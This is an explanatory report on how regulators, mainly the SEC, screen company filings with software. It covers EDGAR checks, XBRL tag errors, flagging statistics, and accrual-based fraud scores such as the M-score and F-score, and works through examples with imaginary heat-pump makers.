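# Automated monitoring of company disclosures by regulators, and its application to AI developers

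## What companies disclose and how regulators check it

Automated monitoring of company disclosures is the use of software to check what companies report about themselves and pick out the reports a person should read. A disclosure is information about itself that a company gives to a regulator or the public, whether required or voluntary. A filing is a document of disclosures submitted to a regulator. Most published evidence on automated monitoring concerns the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies that sell shares or bonds to the public. The approach could in principle extend to developers of large AI models, who now report how they train their systems and what dangers they test for.

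### Why companies disclose, and what

Someone who buys a share in a company knows far less about it than its managers do. US law therefore requires companies to disclose information and leaves buyers to judge whether the shares are worth buying. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a registration statement when it offers securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires it to file quarterly and annual reports afterwards. More than 7,400 companies file regularly under these rules, according to *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General.

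The main document is the annual report, which most US companies file on Form 10-K. SEC rules set the order of its topics, and the SEC investor education office's guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains each one. Three parts matter most for monitoring. The risk factors list the most significant dangers to the business, generally in order of importance, but in practice leave out what the company does about them. In the management's discussion and analysis, managers explain the year's results in their own words, including the trends they know of and the estimates behind the figures. The financial statements give income, assets and debts, cash flows and shareholders' equity, with pages of notes. The estimates deserve more attention than they usually get because they affect reported profit. For example, a company has to guess how many of its customers will never pay, and a more optimistic guess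 raises profit even if nothing else about the business has changed.

An outside auditor, an independent accountant paid by the company, examines the financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under the standard US accounting rules. Most opinions are "unqualified", meaning the auditor has no reservations. For large companies, the auditor also reports on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the books. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify the whole annual report. The auditor's opinion does not cover the risk factors or the management's discussion, so the report's prose gets less outside checking than its numbers.

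The SEC sets the topics companies must cover, forbids materially false or misleading statements, and reviews a selection of filings, but it does not vouch for their disclosures.

These rules may soon loosen. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm expects final rules in early 2027. A companion proposal would leave about 81% of reporting companies exempt from the auditor's report on controls, including the smallest companies, which are exempt already. That 81% accounts for only about 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. If both proposals pass, software that compares one quarter with the next will have fewer reports to compare, and smaller companies will be the ones that lose outside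 checks.

### The path of one filing

Norwick Pumps, an imaginary company that makes heat pumps, increased its revenue from $40 million to $100 million last year. In March it sends its annual report to EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system.

The first check is automated. EDGAR tests the file against technical rules and sends back either an acceptance message or a suspense message. The SEC's *Understand Messages Reported by EDGAR* (2023) lists the possible faults, such as an empty document, a missing end tag or a tax number that does not match the company. An error suspends the filing until the company corrects and resubmits it, while a warning lets it through. Errors in tagged data, meaning figures labelled with standard machine-readable codes, do not always suspend the filing. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updates to EDGAR System* explains that if the tagged data is attached as a separate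 exhibit and contains an error, EDGAR removes the exhibit and accepts the rest, and the company then has to file an amendment. The SEC can also change which faults count as errors. Under its *EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026), EDGAR has generally suspended filings with faulty data on filing fees since March 2026, where before it only issued a warning.

None of this bears on whether Norwick sold any heat pumps. A filing full of invented sales and perfect formatting goes straight through.

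The next step is scoring, which a machine can also do alone. A program compares Norwick's figures with those from its earlier years and from other manufacturers, or searches the text for certain patterns, and produces a score. If the score is high enough, the program flags the filing for human attention, but a flag is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The SEC must review every company at least once every three years, and its staff choose which to review more often. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the agency to consider material corrections to past results, unusual swings in the share price, very large market value, odd price-to-earnings ratios among emerging companies, importance to a sector of the economy, and any other factor it considers relevant. A program could compute most of these, but the last leaves room for staff judgement or a computed score. The SEC keeps its further criteria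 secret "to preserve the integrity and effectiveness" of selection, according to its *Filing Review Process* (2019). Its staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports across fiscal years 2023 and 2024, an average of fewer than one a year for every two companies.

Suppose the staff pick Norwick. Its report goes to the manufacturing office, one of nine industry offices in a program of just under 300 people, most of them accountants and lawyers. Staff there may review the whole report, only the financial statements and related disclosures, or only one or two specific issues. Software can help by fetching information and doing calculations. In a March 2025 survey by the SEC Office of Inspector General, staff suggested automating searches for relevant information and the preparation of financial ratios, but insisted that people continue to do any work that calls for professional judgement. Their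 own jobs are at issue, and the survey predates the strongest current language models, so their answers are better evidence of what staff would accept than of what software can do.

If a filing looks incomplete or wrong, SEC staff first consider whether the missing information would be material to understanding the company and to a decision to invest in it. They may then send a comment letter asking the company for an explanation or a change. A language model could plausibly draft the letter, but deciding whether to send it is a separate task. In 2017 the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended a control that would let staff trace every comment back to the written reports of the examiner and reviewer before a letter went out. A program that proposed comments would have to leave a similar record.

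Norwick answers point by point. A good explanation often settles the question. Otherwise the company amends the filing or promises to improve the next one, and several rounds of letters may follow. The company can ask for reconsideration at any stage, from anyone up to the division's director. The SEC publishes the letters and replies on EDGAR at least 20 business days after the review ends. Many reviews end without the staff sending a letter.

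Two more serious outcomes are possible. If Norwick's published figures turn out to be wrong in a way that matters, it issues a restatement, a published correction of an earlier filing. If the staff suspect deceit, they can refer the matter to the SEC's Division of Enforcement, whose lawyers and accountants investigate and may bring a case. *SEC forms specialized unit to tackle accounting fraud* (Ho, 2026) reported that the division set up a dedicated accounting unit in August 2026. The SEC publishes an account of each accounting case it brings, called an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release ("enforcement release" in this report). Software can sort the documents in an investigation, but officials decide whether to accuse somebody and must defend that decision.

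### Suptech and its neighbours

Supervisory technology, or suptech, is software that a regulator uses to collect, check or analyse information about the firms it oversees. Broeders and Prenio, in *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)*, define it more narrowly as supervisors' use of innovative technology, which would exclude EDGAR's older format checks. Surveys often use this narrower definition, which affects their totals. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), in *Making suptech work*, trace the word to Singapore's financial regulator in 2017. They cite a count of 171 authorities in 107 countries with live tools by 2024, up from 54 in 2022, and add that only a few authorities describe the tools as integral to their supervision.

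Companies buy regtech, short for regulatory technology, to help them meet their obligations to regulators, for instance by preparing reports or checking the identity of new customers. If Norwick runs a program over its draft annual report to find mistakes before the SEC does, that is regtech, even if the SEC later runs the same program.

Trading surveillance, which searches orders, prices and transactions for signs of insider dealing or manipulation, is separate from disclosure monitoring, which searches what a company has written about itself. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, treats market surveillance as a distinct use of technology in *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020). Some authorities told the Board that they had trouble building surveillance tools because the tools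 need large volumes of data from many sources. How well those tools work is weak evidence about software that reads annual reports. But the Board also warns that supervisors who rely too heavily on such tools may drift towards the risks that are easy to measure, and this applies to both kinds of monitoring.

### Four things a program may find

Software that screens filings may find a formatting error, an unusual figure, a breach of the rules or a fraud. People tend not to distinguish between these, which makes the software sound much better or much worse than it is.

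Formatting errors are the simplest to detect because the rules are written for machines. Without human help, a program can check whether a required tag is present.

An unusual figure is one that stands out from a company's past or from its peers. For example, Norwick's customers owed it $4 million at the end of last year and $20 million at the end of this year. Dividing each sum by that year's revenue and multiplying by 365 gives the average time a customer takes to pay, which rose from about 37 days to 73. Sales more than doubled while the time customers took to pay also doubled. A program should flag this sort of pattern because a company that books imaginary sales also ends up with unpaid bills.

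But Norwick is honest. It used to sell to plumbers who paid within about a month, and this year it won large contracts with housing developers who pay after three months. The program correctly identified the figure as unusual, but all of Norwick's figures follow the accounting rules, so there was no breach.

A hypothetical rival, Selby Heating, files exactly the same figures, but it counted as sold a large batch of pumps that were still in its own warehouse in December, with no customer committed to them. This breaks the rules and makes the filing misstated. A misstatement is a figure or statement that departs from what the rules require, by error or by intent. No program can tell the two companies apart from these figures alone. That takes other evidence, such as delivery notes, signed contracts, or whether the cash arrives over the following months. Regulators send comment letters largely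 to ask for that kind of evidence. Programs can detect some breaches unaided, such as a missing required section, but those are seldom the ones that cost investors money.

A misstatement is fraud only if it is intentional. If Selby's bookkeeper misread the rule, the company made an error and must correct it publicly. If the finance chief knew the pumps had not left the warehouse and counted them to hit a profit target, it is fraud, and the proof is probably in emails and testimony rather than in any filing. So a model that researchers say "detects fraud" has usually ranked filings by how closely they resemble past ones that someone else had already investigated.

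### Counting hits and misses

To judge such a ranking, researchers need to know which filings were actually misstated. For this they use labels, which classify each past filing as misstated or sound. As a hypothetical example, suppose a program goes through 100 filings.

| | Misstated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

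Suppose that 5 of 100 filings are misstated, and that a program flags 10 filings, 3 of which are misstated. The base rate is the share of all filings that are misstated, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged filings that are misstated, or 30%. Recall is the share of misstated filings that the program flags, or 60%. A regulator with few staff cares about precision because each false flag takes time to check, while an investor in one of the two missed companies would care about recall. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises recall but reduces precision.

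Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the program's performance. The program classified 91 of the 100 filings correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have classified 95 correctly. Comparing the program with chance is fairer. Ten filings picked at random would contain 0.5 misstated filings on average, while the ten the program flagged contained three, six times as many.

The base rate also has a strong grip on precision. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of sound filings that the program wrongly flags (here 7 of 95, about 7.4%). Then

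precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

With b at 5%, this gives the 30% in the table. If b falls to 1% and the program stays the same, precision falls to about 8%, or roughly twelve false flags for every true one. A result from a sample in which researchers included a high proportion of known frauds is therefore a poor guide to precision on all the filings a regulator receives in a year, unless someone redoes this calculation with the proportion of frauds in those filings.

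Most published results come from back-tests, in which researchers run a model on past filings whose outcome is now known. A fair back-test gives the model only what was available on the day of each filing. Labeling which filings were deceitful is harder. Restatements include many honest mistakes, so a model trained on them learns to find errors as well as deceit. Enforcement releases come closer to proven misconduct, but they exist only where the SEC chose to bring a case, and its willingness to do so varies. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, down from 456 the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), but this does not prove that misconduct fell by a quarter.

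If no one ever caught Selby's filing, it would be labeled "sound", and a model that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong in the back-test. The law's instruction to look harder at companies that have already restated may skew the labels further, because the extra scrutiny gives known offenders more chances to be caught again.

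## The data regulators hold on companies

Anyone reading Norwick's annual report can tell that the 20.0 beside "accounts receivable" means $20 million that customers owe, but a program can't tell this from the number alone. Since 2009 the SEC has therefore required companies to tag the figures in their financial statements, in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). A 2018 rule moved the tags from a separate copy into the document that people read.

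The tags cover only part of what a company files. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), 43 of 55 forms, schedules and statements require some machine-readable data. In an annual report, companies must tag the cover page, the financial statements with their notes, and a few other topics such as cybersecurity. They do not have to tag the risk factors or management's discussion, so checks that rely on tags miss most of the prose.

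### What a tag records

Norwick's tag for the $20 million has five main parts.

| Part | Norwick's tag | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AccountsReceivableNetCurrent, the standard name for money customers owe within a year | The code for a different item |
| Period | 31 December, the date of the balance sheet | The wrong date |
| Unit | US dollars | A number of shares |
| Scale | Millions | Thousands |
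| Sign | Positive | Negative |

Some figures describe a single day, such as the $20 million Norwick's customers owed it on 31 December, and others cover a period, such as its revenue for the year. Plus and minus signs cause errors because accountants often print costs in brackets, as if they were negative. The code for a cost already means money going out, so the tagged number should be positive. A company that copies the brackets into the tag has reported a negative cost.

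The codes come from a taxonomy, a dictionary of accounting terms published by the US accounting standard-setter. Companies also file a list of which items add up to which totals, so a program can check the totals. Tagging is fairly cheap. The SEC estimated in 2023 that smaller companies typically pay outside services $1,500 to $5,000 a year for it, and larger ones $5,000 to $30,000.

### Checking the arithmetic

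Equity is what would be left for shareholders if a company paid all its debts, so on every balance sheet

assets = liabilities + equity.

Norwick has assets of $70 million and liabilities of $45 million. Its equity is $25 million, which is the $30 million that shareholders paid in less $5 million of early losses. Suppose Norwick tags its liabilities in thousands instead of millions, or tags the losses, printed as (5.0), without the minus sign.

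| $ million | Correct tags | Scale error | Sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Liabilities | 45 | 0.045 | 45 |
| Paid in by shareholders | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Accumulated losses | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Liabilities plus equity | 70 | 25.045 | 80 |
| Gap | 0 | 44.955 | −10 |

A program detects a wrong sign or a wrong unit on a balance sheet by checking whether the totals match. A gap of exactly twice some figure on the sheet suggests that the figure has the wrong sign, while a gap of 99.9% of a figure suggests that it was entered in thousands instead of millions.

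If Norwick had tagged every figure in thousands, the sheet would still balance, and a program would have to compare it with last year's to detect the error. The equation also can't catch errors in figures that aren't part of a sum, such as the public float. This is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, and it appears on the cover of the annual report. In 2025 SEC staff found a company whose float was $78 million in the readable document but $78 in the tag, according to a notice passed on by XBRL US (2025), the nonprofit that promotes the format in the United States. The float helps decide a company's size class and therefore which rules apply to it. A program could catch this mistake by comparing the tag with the printed number.

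Selby Heating, the rival that counted unsold pumps as sold, is a harder case. Suppose those pumps cost $5 million to make and Selby booked them as an $8 million sale. Ignoring tax, its books change like this.

| $ million | Correct books | As filed |
|---|---|---|
| Owed by customers | 12 | 20 |
| Unsold pumps | 19 | 14 |
| Other assets | 36 | 36 |
| Assets | 67 | 70 |
| Liabilities | 45 | 45 |
| Equity | 22 | 25 |

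Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two places, so the books still balance if a bookkeeper enters an invented sale in the normal way. Selby's tags match its printed report and its totals add up. Arithmetic checks catch careless arithmetic, which a competent fraudster avoids.

### Errors and company-made codes

An XBRL US committee writes free checks that companies can run on tagged filings before submitting them. XBRL US lists 202 checks approved by October 2026. When the committee released its first set, errors in the data those checks covered fell by 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, according to XBRL US (2016). The committee produced that figure itself, without a comparison group, but companies plausibly fix more mistakes when they have a free tool to find them.

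Companies still make many errors. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,545 error messages that these checks had produced for 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. Only about a tenth concerned totals that did not match their parts. Another 8% were negative values for items that cannot be negative, and about a quarter were mistakes in how the company had arranged or combined its items. Error rates cannot be calculated from these counts because the paper omits the number of tags that passed the checks. Companies also keep making the same mistakes. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024), which staff keep updating, includes reminders from 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025 about scale errors.

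A model that uses only the tags may flag an honest company because someone tagged a figure with the wrong scale, even if the printed report is correct.

Custom tags, the codes that companies invent themselves, cause a different problem, because they can make data hard to find. A company may create one only if the standard list has no suitable code. If Norwick invents a code for heat-pump revenue, a program that looks up every pump maker's revenue may find nothing for Norwick. Custom tags made up 17% of line-item tags in 2024, down from 18% in 2023, according to XBRL US's (2025) summary of an SEC analysis. The rate was 16% among the larger companies. Tsai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging*, counted 446,338 different codes in nearly 110,000 annual and quarterly reports. After they merged all the custom codes into one category and the rare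 standard codes into another, 3,420 were left.

Heavy use of custom tags may be a warning sign. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) concludes that heavy use reflects weak disclosure and that SEC review reduces such use. Still, a company with an unusual business has good reason to create its own tags, so heavy use alone would be a weak flag.

Researchers have found partial solutions. *FinTagging* (2025) describes a method that compared the wording of nearly 200,000 custom tags with the standard codes and found plausible matches for a substantial share. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) matches codes mainly by comparing the reported figures. Each annual report repeats figures from earlier years, so if last year's $100 million appears under a different code in this year's report, the two codes probably mean the same thing. This helps a program follow Norwick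 over time, but doesn't help much to compare Norwick with Selby.

### Language models as tag checkers

Wang and colleagues turned some of their error messages into 1,102 test problems and gave them to 13 language models from 2024 and 2025. The first task was to find wrongly coded items in a filing. Given up to 20 guesses, the best model named at least one correct item in 12.42% of problems. The second task was to identify which of three mistakes connected two given items. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 91.82% of the time, but eight of the 13 models did worse than the one in three expected from guessing. The third task was to find a reported figure and recalculate what it should have been, and the best model got 13.86% right.

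That last score is a weaker measure of the models than it seems. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, found that the text supplied for 132 of the 332 recalculation problems lacked the necessary figure, so no model could have scored much more than 60%. A 2026 contest used 680 new problems with complete filings, and the two best entries solved 97.79%. Beskorovainyi entered a program that follows the published checks and uses no machine learning. It solved 95.29% and can work through 680 problems in 1.4 seconds.

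The remaining difficulty is mostly in choosing the right figure. A filing may give several values for one item and date, such as one for each line of business. At least 11 of one winning entry's 12 "calculation errors", and 12 of the other's 13, were on problems where the answer was the reported figure with its sign reversed, so they required no arithmetic beyond changing the sign.

A regulator checking whether totals add up should simply run the rules. Language models could be more useful for judging whether a code fits the item it describes, which depends on meaning. The poor scores on that task come from models that are now well out of date. Neither test measures how often a model would flag a sound filing, because every problem came from a filing that a rule had already caught.

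Tags also help language models read filings. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes a study of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The error rate in extracting numbers fell to 9.19% when the models received tagged data instead of plain text or web pages. That is still about one wrong number in eleven, too many for a system used to accuse companies of mistakes.

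### The US and European regimes

The European Union's counterpart to the US rules is the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), which applies to companies with securities on the EU's regulated markets. US companies tag quarterly and annual reports, including individual figures in the notes, whereas ESEF covers only annual reports, and companies tag most of the notes as blocks of text. But the EU handles custom codes better. A company that creates one must generally link it to the closest broader standard code, a practice known as anchoring, so a program can at least identify Norwick's heat-pump revenue as a kind of revenue. The error counts above all come from US filings and may not apply to Europe.

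US filings are also kept in one place, EDGAR, while European companies file with national bodies. The EU is building a European Single Access Point (ESAP) to bring the European filings together. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) began collecting data from the national bodies on 10 July 2026 and must open the site to the public by July 2027 (ESMA, 2026). The system checks submissions as they arrive, according to XBRL International's *Data collection begins for ESAP hub* (2026).

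In the United States, the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 requires financial regulators to adopt common data standards. Their joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but companies' reporting duties will not change until each agency applies it in its own rules over the next two years, as Mondaq's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards To Implement The Financial Data Transparency Act* explains. The most useful part for monitoring is probably a 20-character code for each legal entity, which FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* describes. A program could use this code to match a company's SEC filings with its reports to a banking regulator without relying on company names.

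The SEC's pending proposal would let each company choose whether to report quarterly or half-yearly. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that the choice could make reporting less standardized. Four accounting professors argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. If one company reported quarterly and another half-yearly, a screening program would compare fresh figures with old ones for part of each year.

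### Records from outside the company

Selby can make its filing consistent because it writes every line of it. Regulators can also draw on records that other people produce.

| Record | Who produces it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | The company, sometimes under pressure from its auditor or the SEC | Delay |
| Auditor changes | The company, with a letter from the departing auditor | Choose the auditor, but not write the letter |
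| Share prices | Buyers and sellers | Mislead them |
| Analyst forecasts | Analysts, mostly at banks and brokers | Steer them with its own predictions |
| Insider trades | Executives, directors and large shareholders | Restrict when staff trade |
| Tips | Employees, customers, rivals | Discourage them |

A US company must announce within four business days that investors should no longer rely on its past financial statements, or that it has changed auditors. It must also disclose any disagreement with the departing auditor about the accounts, and the auditor states in a letter whether it accepts the company's version. Insiders generally report their trades within two business days. The SEC also pays for useful tips, and a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties.

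A company does not control share prices, forecasts or tips, but some of them still depend on what it says. If investors believe Selby's invented sales, the share price rises and analysts raise their forecasts. Both then appear to confirm the filing, although they are based on it. Prices are more informative when they fall while reported profits rise, since some investors may know something the filing leaves out. Forecasts are better evidence of motive, because they show the target that Selby's finance chief was under pressure to meet. Heavy selling by executives before bad news can also point to a motive, though executives sell shares for ordinary reasons too.

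The best evidence comes from people who learned the facts without reading the filing. A warehouse worker can tell the SEC that the pumps never left the building, and a housing developer's accounts will show no debt to Selby. Selby would have to get other people to lie, as well as falsify its own books, to fool a program that had this evidence. But regulators usually get customers' accounts and bank statements only after they open an investigation, so these records rarely help them decide which companies to investigate.

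Short positions, which are bets that a company's share price will fall, would be another useful signal. Large investment managers already report many of their shareholdings each quarter in machine-readable form. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring them to report large short positions too, but it has since exempted them from the rule until January 2028.

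## Tests of models that score financial figures

Selby's books balance even though one of its sales is fake. The most likely sign of this is that Selby never receives the money. Most models that score financial figures look for some version of this sign, and researchers have tested them on past filings since the 1990s.

### Profit without cash

Companies record a sale when they have earned it, which may be months before the customer pays. An accrual is the resulting gap between profit and cash. The rest of Norwick's accounts, which are also imaginary, show how the gap arises.

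| $ million | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 100 |
| Profit | 1 | 3 |
| Cash | 10 | 6 |
| Owed by customers | 4 | 20 |
| Unsold pumps | 8 | 14 |
| Factory and equipment | 28 | 30 |
| Total assets | 50 | 70 |
| Unpaid bills | 18 | 28 |
| Debt | 10 | 17 |
| Equity | 22 | 25 |

Customers owed Norwick $16 million more at the end of the year than at the start, so it has not yet collected that part of its revenue. Its stock of unsold pumps grew by $6 million, a cost that will not reduce profit until the pumps sell. Norwick's own unpaid bills rose by $10 million, which offsets part of these increases. Its accruals for the year are therefore 16 + 6 − 10 = $12 million, or 20% of its average assets.

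Accruals are a normal part of business, and most reverse within months as customers pay. So the useful question is how large accruals would normally be for a company of Norwick's size and growth.

The modified Jones model is a common way to estimate this. Its formula is

accruals = a + b × (1 / A) + c × (ΔS − ΔR) / A + d × ΔP / A + e

Accruals are measured as a share of assets, A is total assets at the start of the year, and ΔS, ΔR and ΔP are the changes in sales, in what customers owe, and in factories and equipment. A program takes every company in the same industry that year and finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit their accruals. The formula's prediction is the "normal" amount, and the remainder, e, is the "discretionary" part, which may reflect managers' choices.

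Suppose the fit for Norwick's industry gives c = 0.1 and values close to zero for the other coefficients. Norwick's normal accruals are then 0.1 × (60 − 16) / 50, or about 9% of assets, and the remaining 11% counts as abnormal. The model subtracts ΔR because a jump in unpaid sales may itself be manipulation. This raises Norwick's abnormal accruals even though housing developers really did buy its pumps on credit.

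Estimating normal accruals adds little. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) compared several accrual measures on companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. Plain accruals separated the misstated years from the others better than the modified Jones remainder did. The researchers attributed this to errors in estimating what is normal for an industry. Accruals in the misstated years were 12.6% of assets by a broad measure, against 3.2% for companies in general.

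### The M-score

Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, combined accruals with seven other ratios in a formula now called the M-score.

| Ratio | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables | Money owed by customers ÷ sales, this year over last year | 0.920 |
| Gross margin | (Sales − cost of goods sold) ÷ sales, last year over this year | 0.528 |
| Asset quality | Share of assets that are not current assets, securities, or property and equipment, this year over last year | 0.404 |
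| Sales growth | Sales this year ÷ sales last year | 0.892 |
| Depreciation | Depreciation ÷ (depreciation + property and equipment), last year over this year | 0.115 |
| Overheads | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last year | −0.172 |
| Borrowing | (Current liabilities + long-term debt) ÷ total assets, this year over last year | −0.327 |
| Accruals | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | 4.679 |

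The M-score is a weighted sum of financial ratios minus 4.84. A standard normal table converts the score into a probability of manipulation. Analysts often treat a score above −1.78 as a warning. The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, sorts the ratios into signs of manipulation, such as rising receivables, and motives for it. Beneish designed each ratio so that a higher value should mean more risk, but the fitted model gave negative weights to the overheads and borrowing ratios.

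A company whose first seven ratios all equal 1, with no accruals, scores −2.48, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. Norwick's receivables ratio is 2 and its sales growth is 2.5. If its other ratios stay at 1 and its accruals at zero, its score rises to −0.22, a probability of about 41%. More than half of that rise comes from sales growth, which Norwick reported truthfully. Including its real accruals would raise the score further.

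Beneish compared a small group of known manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years. Because the group was small, the weights are uncertain, and they reflect frauds from decades ago.

### The F-score

Dechow and colleagues wanted a score that anyone could calculate from an annual report and compare across all companies. They read the enforcement releases the SEC issued between 1982 and 2005 and found 676 companies that had misstated at least one annual or quarterly report. Misstated revenue was the most common problem, found at 54% of them. They then fitted a formula to 494 misstated company-years and 132,967 others.

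| Variable | Calculation | Norwick | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals, broad measure | (Rise in equity − rise in cash) ÷ average assets | 0.117 | 0.790 | 0.09 |
| Change in receivables | Rise ÷ average assets | 0.267 | 2.518 | 0.67 |
| Change in inventory | Rise in unsold goods ÷ average assets | 0.100 | 1.191 | 0.12 |
| Soft assets | Share of assets that are neither cash nor property and equipment | 0.486 | 1.979 | 0.96 |
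| Change in cash sales | Growth in (sales − rise in receivables) | 1.154 | 0.171 | 0.20 |
| Change in return on assets | Change in (profit ÷ average assets) | 0.025 | −0.932 | −0.02 |
| New financing | 1 if the company issued shares or debt, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.029 | 1.03 |

(The changes in cash sales and return on assets assume that last year Norwick's receivables rose by $1 million and its assets averaged $40 million. The broad accrual measure has a longer definition in the paper, but for a company without preferred shares it reduces to the one in the table.)

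The products add up to 3.05. Subtracting the formula's constant, 7.89, gives −4.84. The next step turns this into a probability:

e^(−4.84) / (1 + e^(−4.84)) = 0.0078.

In the researchers' data, 494 of 133,461 company-years were misstated, a base rate of 0.0037. Dividing Norwick's 0.0078 by that rate gives an F-score of 2.1, so by this formula Norwick is about twice as likely as the average company to have misstated its accounts. Dechow and colleagues call a score above 1 "above normal risk" and a score above 2.45 "high risk". Only a tenth of the company-years without misstatements scored above 1.85, so Norwick looks more suspicious than at least 90% of them, although its accounts are honest.

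Selby filed the same figures as Norwick, so if its figures for the previous year also matched, it too scores 2.1. With correct books it would have scored about 1.6, so the fraud adds only about 0.5. The rest of the score comes from Selby being a fast-growing company that raises money and sells on credit.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, scored 2.76 on its figures for 2000. Soft assets and new financing contributed 2.6 of the 3.3 points added to the model's constant, and accruals contributed almost nothing.

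Across the whole sample, the 20% of company-years with the highest scores contained 51% of the misstated ones. But flagging misstated years also means flagging a great many sound ones.

| Flag scores above | Misstated years caught | Sound years flagged | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 339 of 494 (69%) | 48,282 (36%) | 142 |
| 2.45 | 93 of 494 (19%) | 6,665 (5%) | 72 |

These rates probably overstate how well the model works, because the researchers measured them on the same filings they had used to set its weights. Adding staff numbers, leases and share prices barely changed the results.

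The average F-score of companies that misstated their accounts rose for up to three years before the misstatement and fell quickly afterwards. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers used up the discretion that accounting rules allow before breaking them, or that they expanded too fast and then hid the disappointing results. A high score may therefore come early enough to be useful. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) builds on this idea with a model that aims to forecast misreporting.

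*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false flags for each true one. Beneish and Vorst judged all seven too costly for auditors. For investors, the benefits exceeded the costs only with the M-score and with the F-score at a strict threshold. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, reports that newer models nearly doubled the M-score's success rate but produced many more false flags. The ranking warrants some caution because Beneish created the M-score and was comparing it with its rivals.

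Beneish and Vorst judged the models more favorably for regulators, finding several worth using. A regulator can open only a limited number of investigations, which reduces the cost of false flags, and they estimated that a wrongly suspected company loses little market value. That conclusion assumes that the regulator keeps its suspicions fairly quiet, since publishing a list of flagged companies would do far more harm.

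### Machine learning and long-running frauds

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) trained a program to find patterns in 28 raw figures from the accounts, such as total assets and money owed by customers, instead of the ratios. They used only readily available financial data so that the model would be cheap to apply to any listed company, as they explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020).

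The program builds decision trees, which sort filings through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether receivables exceed a certain sum. Because a single small tree classifies badly, the program builds thousands, each time giving extra weight to the filings that earlier trees misclassified, and combines their results. Misstated filings are so rare that a tree could do well by classifying every filing as sound, so the program randomly discards most of the sound filings before it builds each tree.

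The researchers trained the model on filings from 1991 to 2001, scored those from 2003, and repeated the process for each year through 2008. The two-year gap allows time for frauds to come to light. Each year they flagged the top 1% of scores, about 60 companies. Over the six years the model found 16 misstated company-years, compared with 9 for a simpler formula using the F-score's variables.

A fraud that spans both the training and test years can spoil this kind of test. Delphi, a car-parts maker, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004. If the model trains on Delphi's 2000 and 2001 filings with the label "misstated", it may flag the 2004 filing because it resembles the earlier ones, which doesn't show whether the model could detect a new fraud. Bao and colleagues knew this and planned to relabel the earlier years as sound whenever a fraud continued into the test year.

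Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that the safeguard had failed for 17 of the 413 cases. Where a company had a gap in its data, the researchers had given the years before and after the gap different case numbers. The program therefore treated Delphi, for example, as two separate frauds and left the early years labelled as misstated. Ten of the 16 hits involved these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original case numbers, the model had 9 hits, and about 2.5% of its flags were correct, slightly below the 2.6% Bao and colleagues had reported for the simpler formula.

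Bao and colleagues at first defended their method and reported 10 hits after adjusting the model's settings. Walker replied that 10 was close to 9 and far from 16. Bao and colleagues published a correction in 2022, and *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) compares it with the original results. The corrected count is 10 hits, against 8 for the simpler formula. Over the whole list, the model still ranks misstated filings above sound ones more often than the formula does. But it is 13% worse on the measure that rewards hits near the top, which is the part a regulator with limited staff would read.

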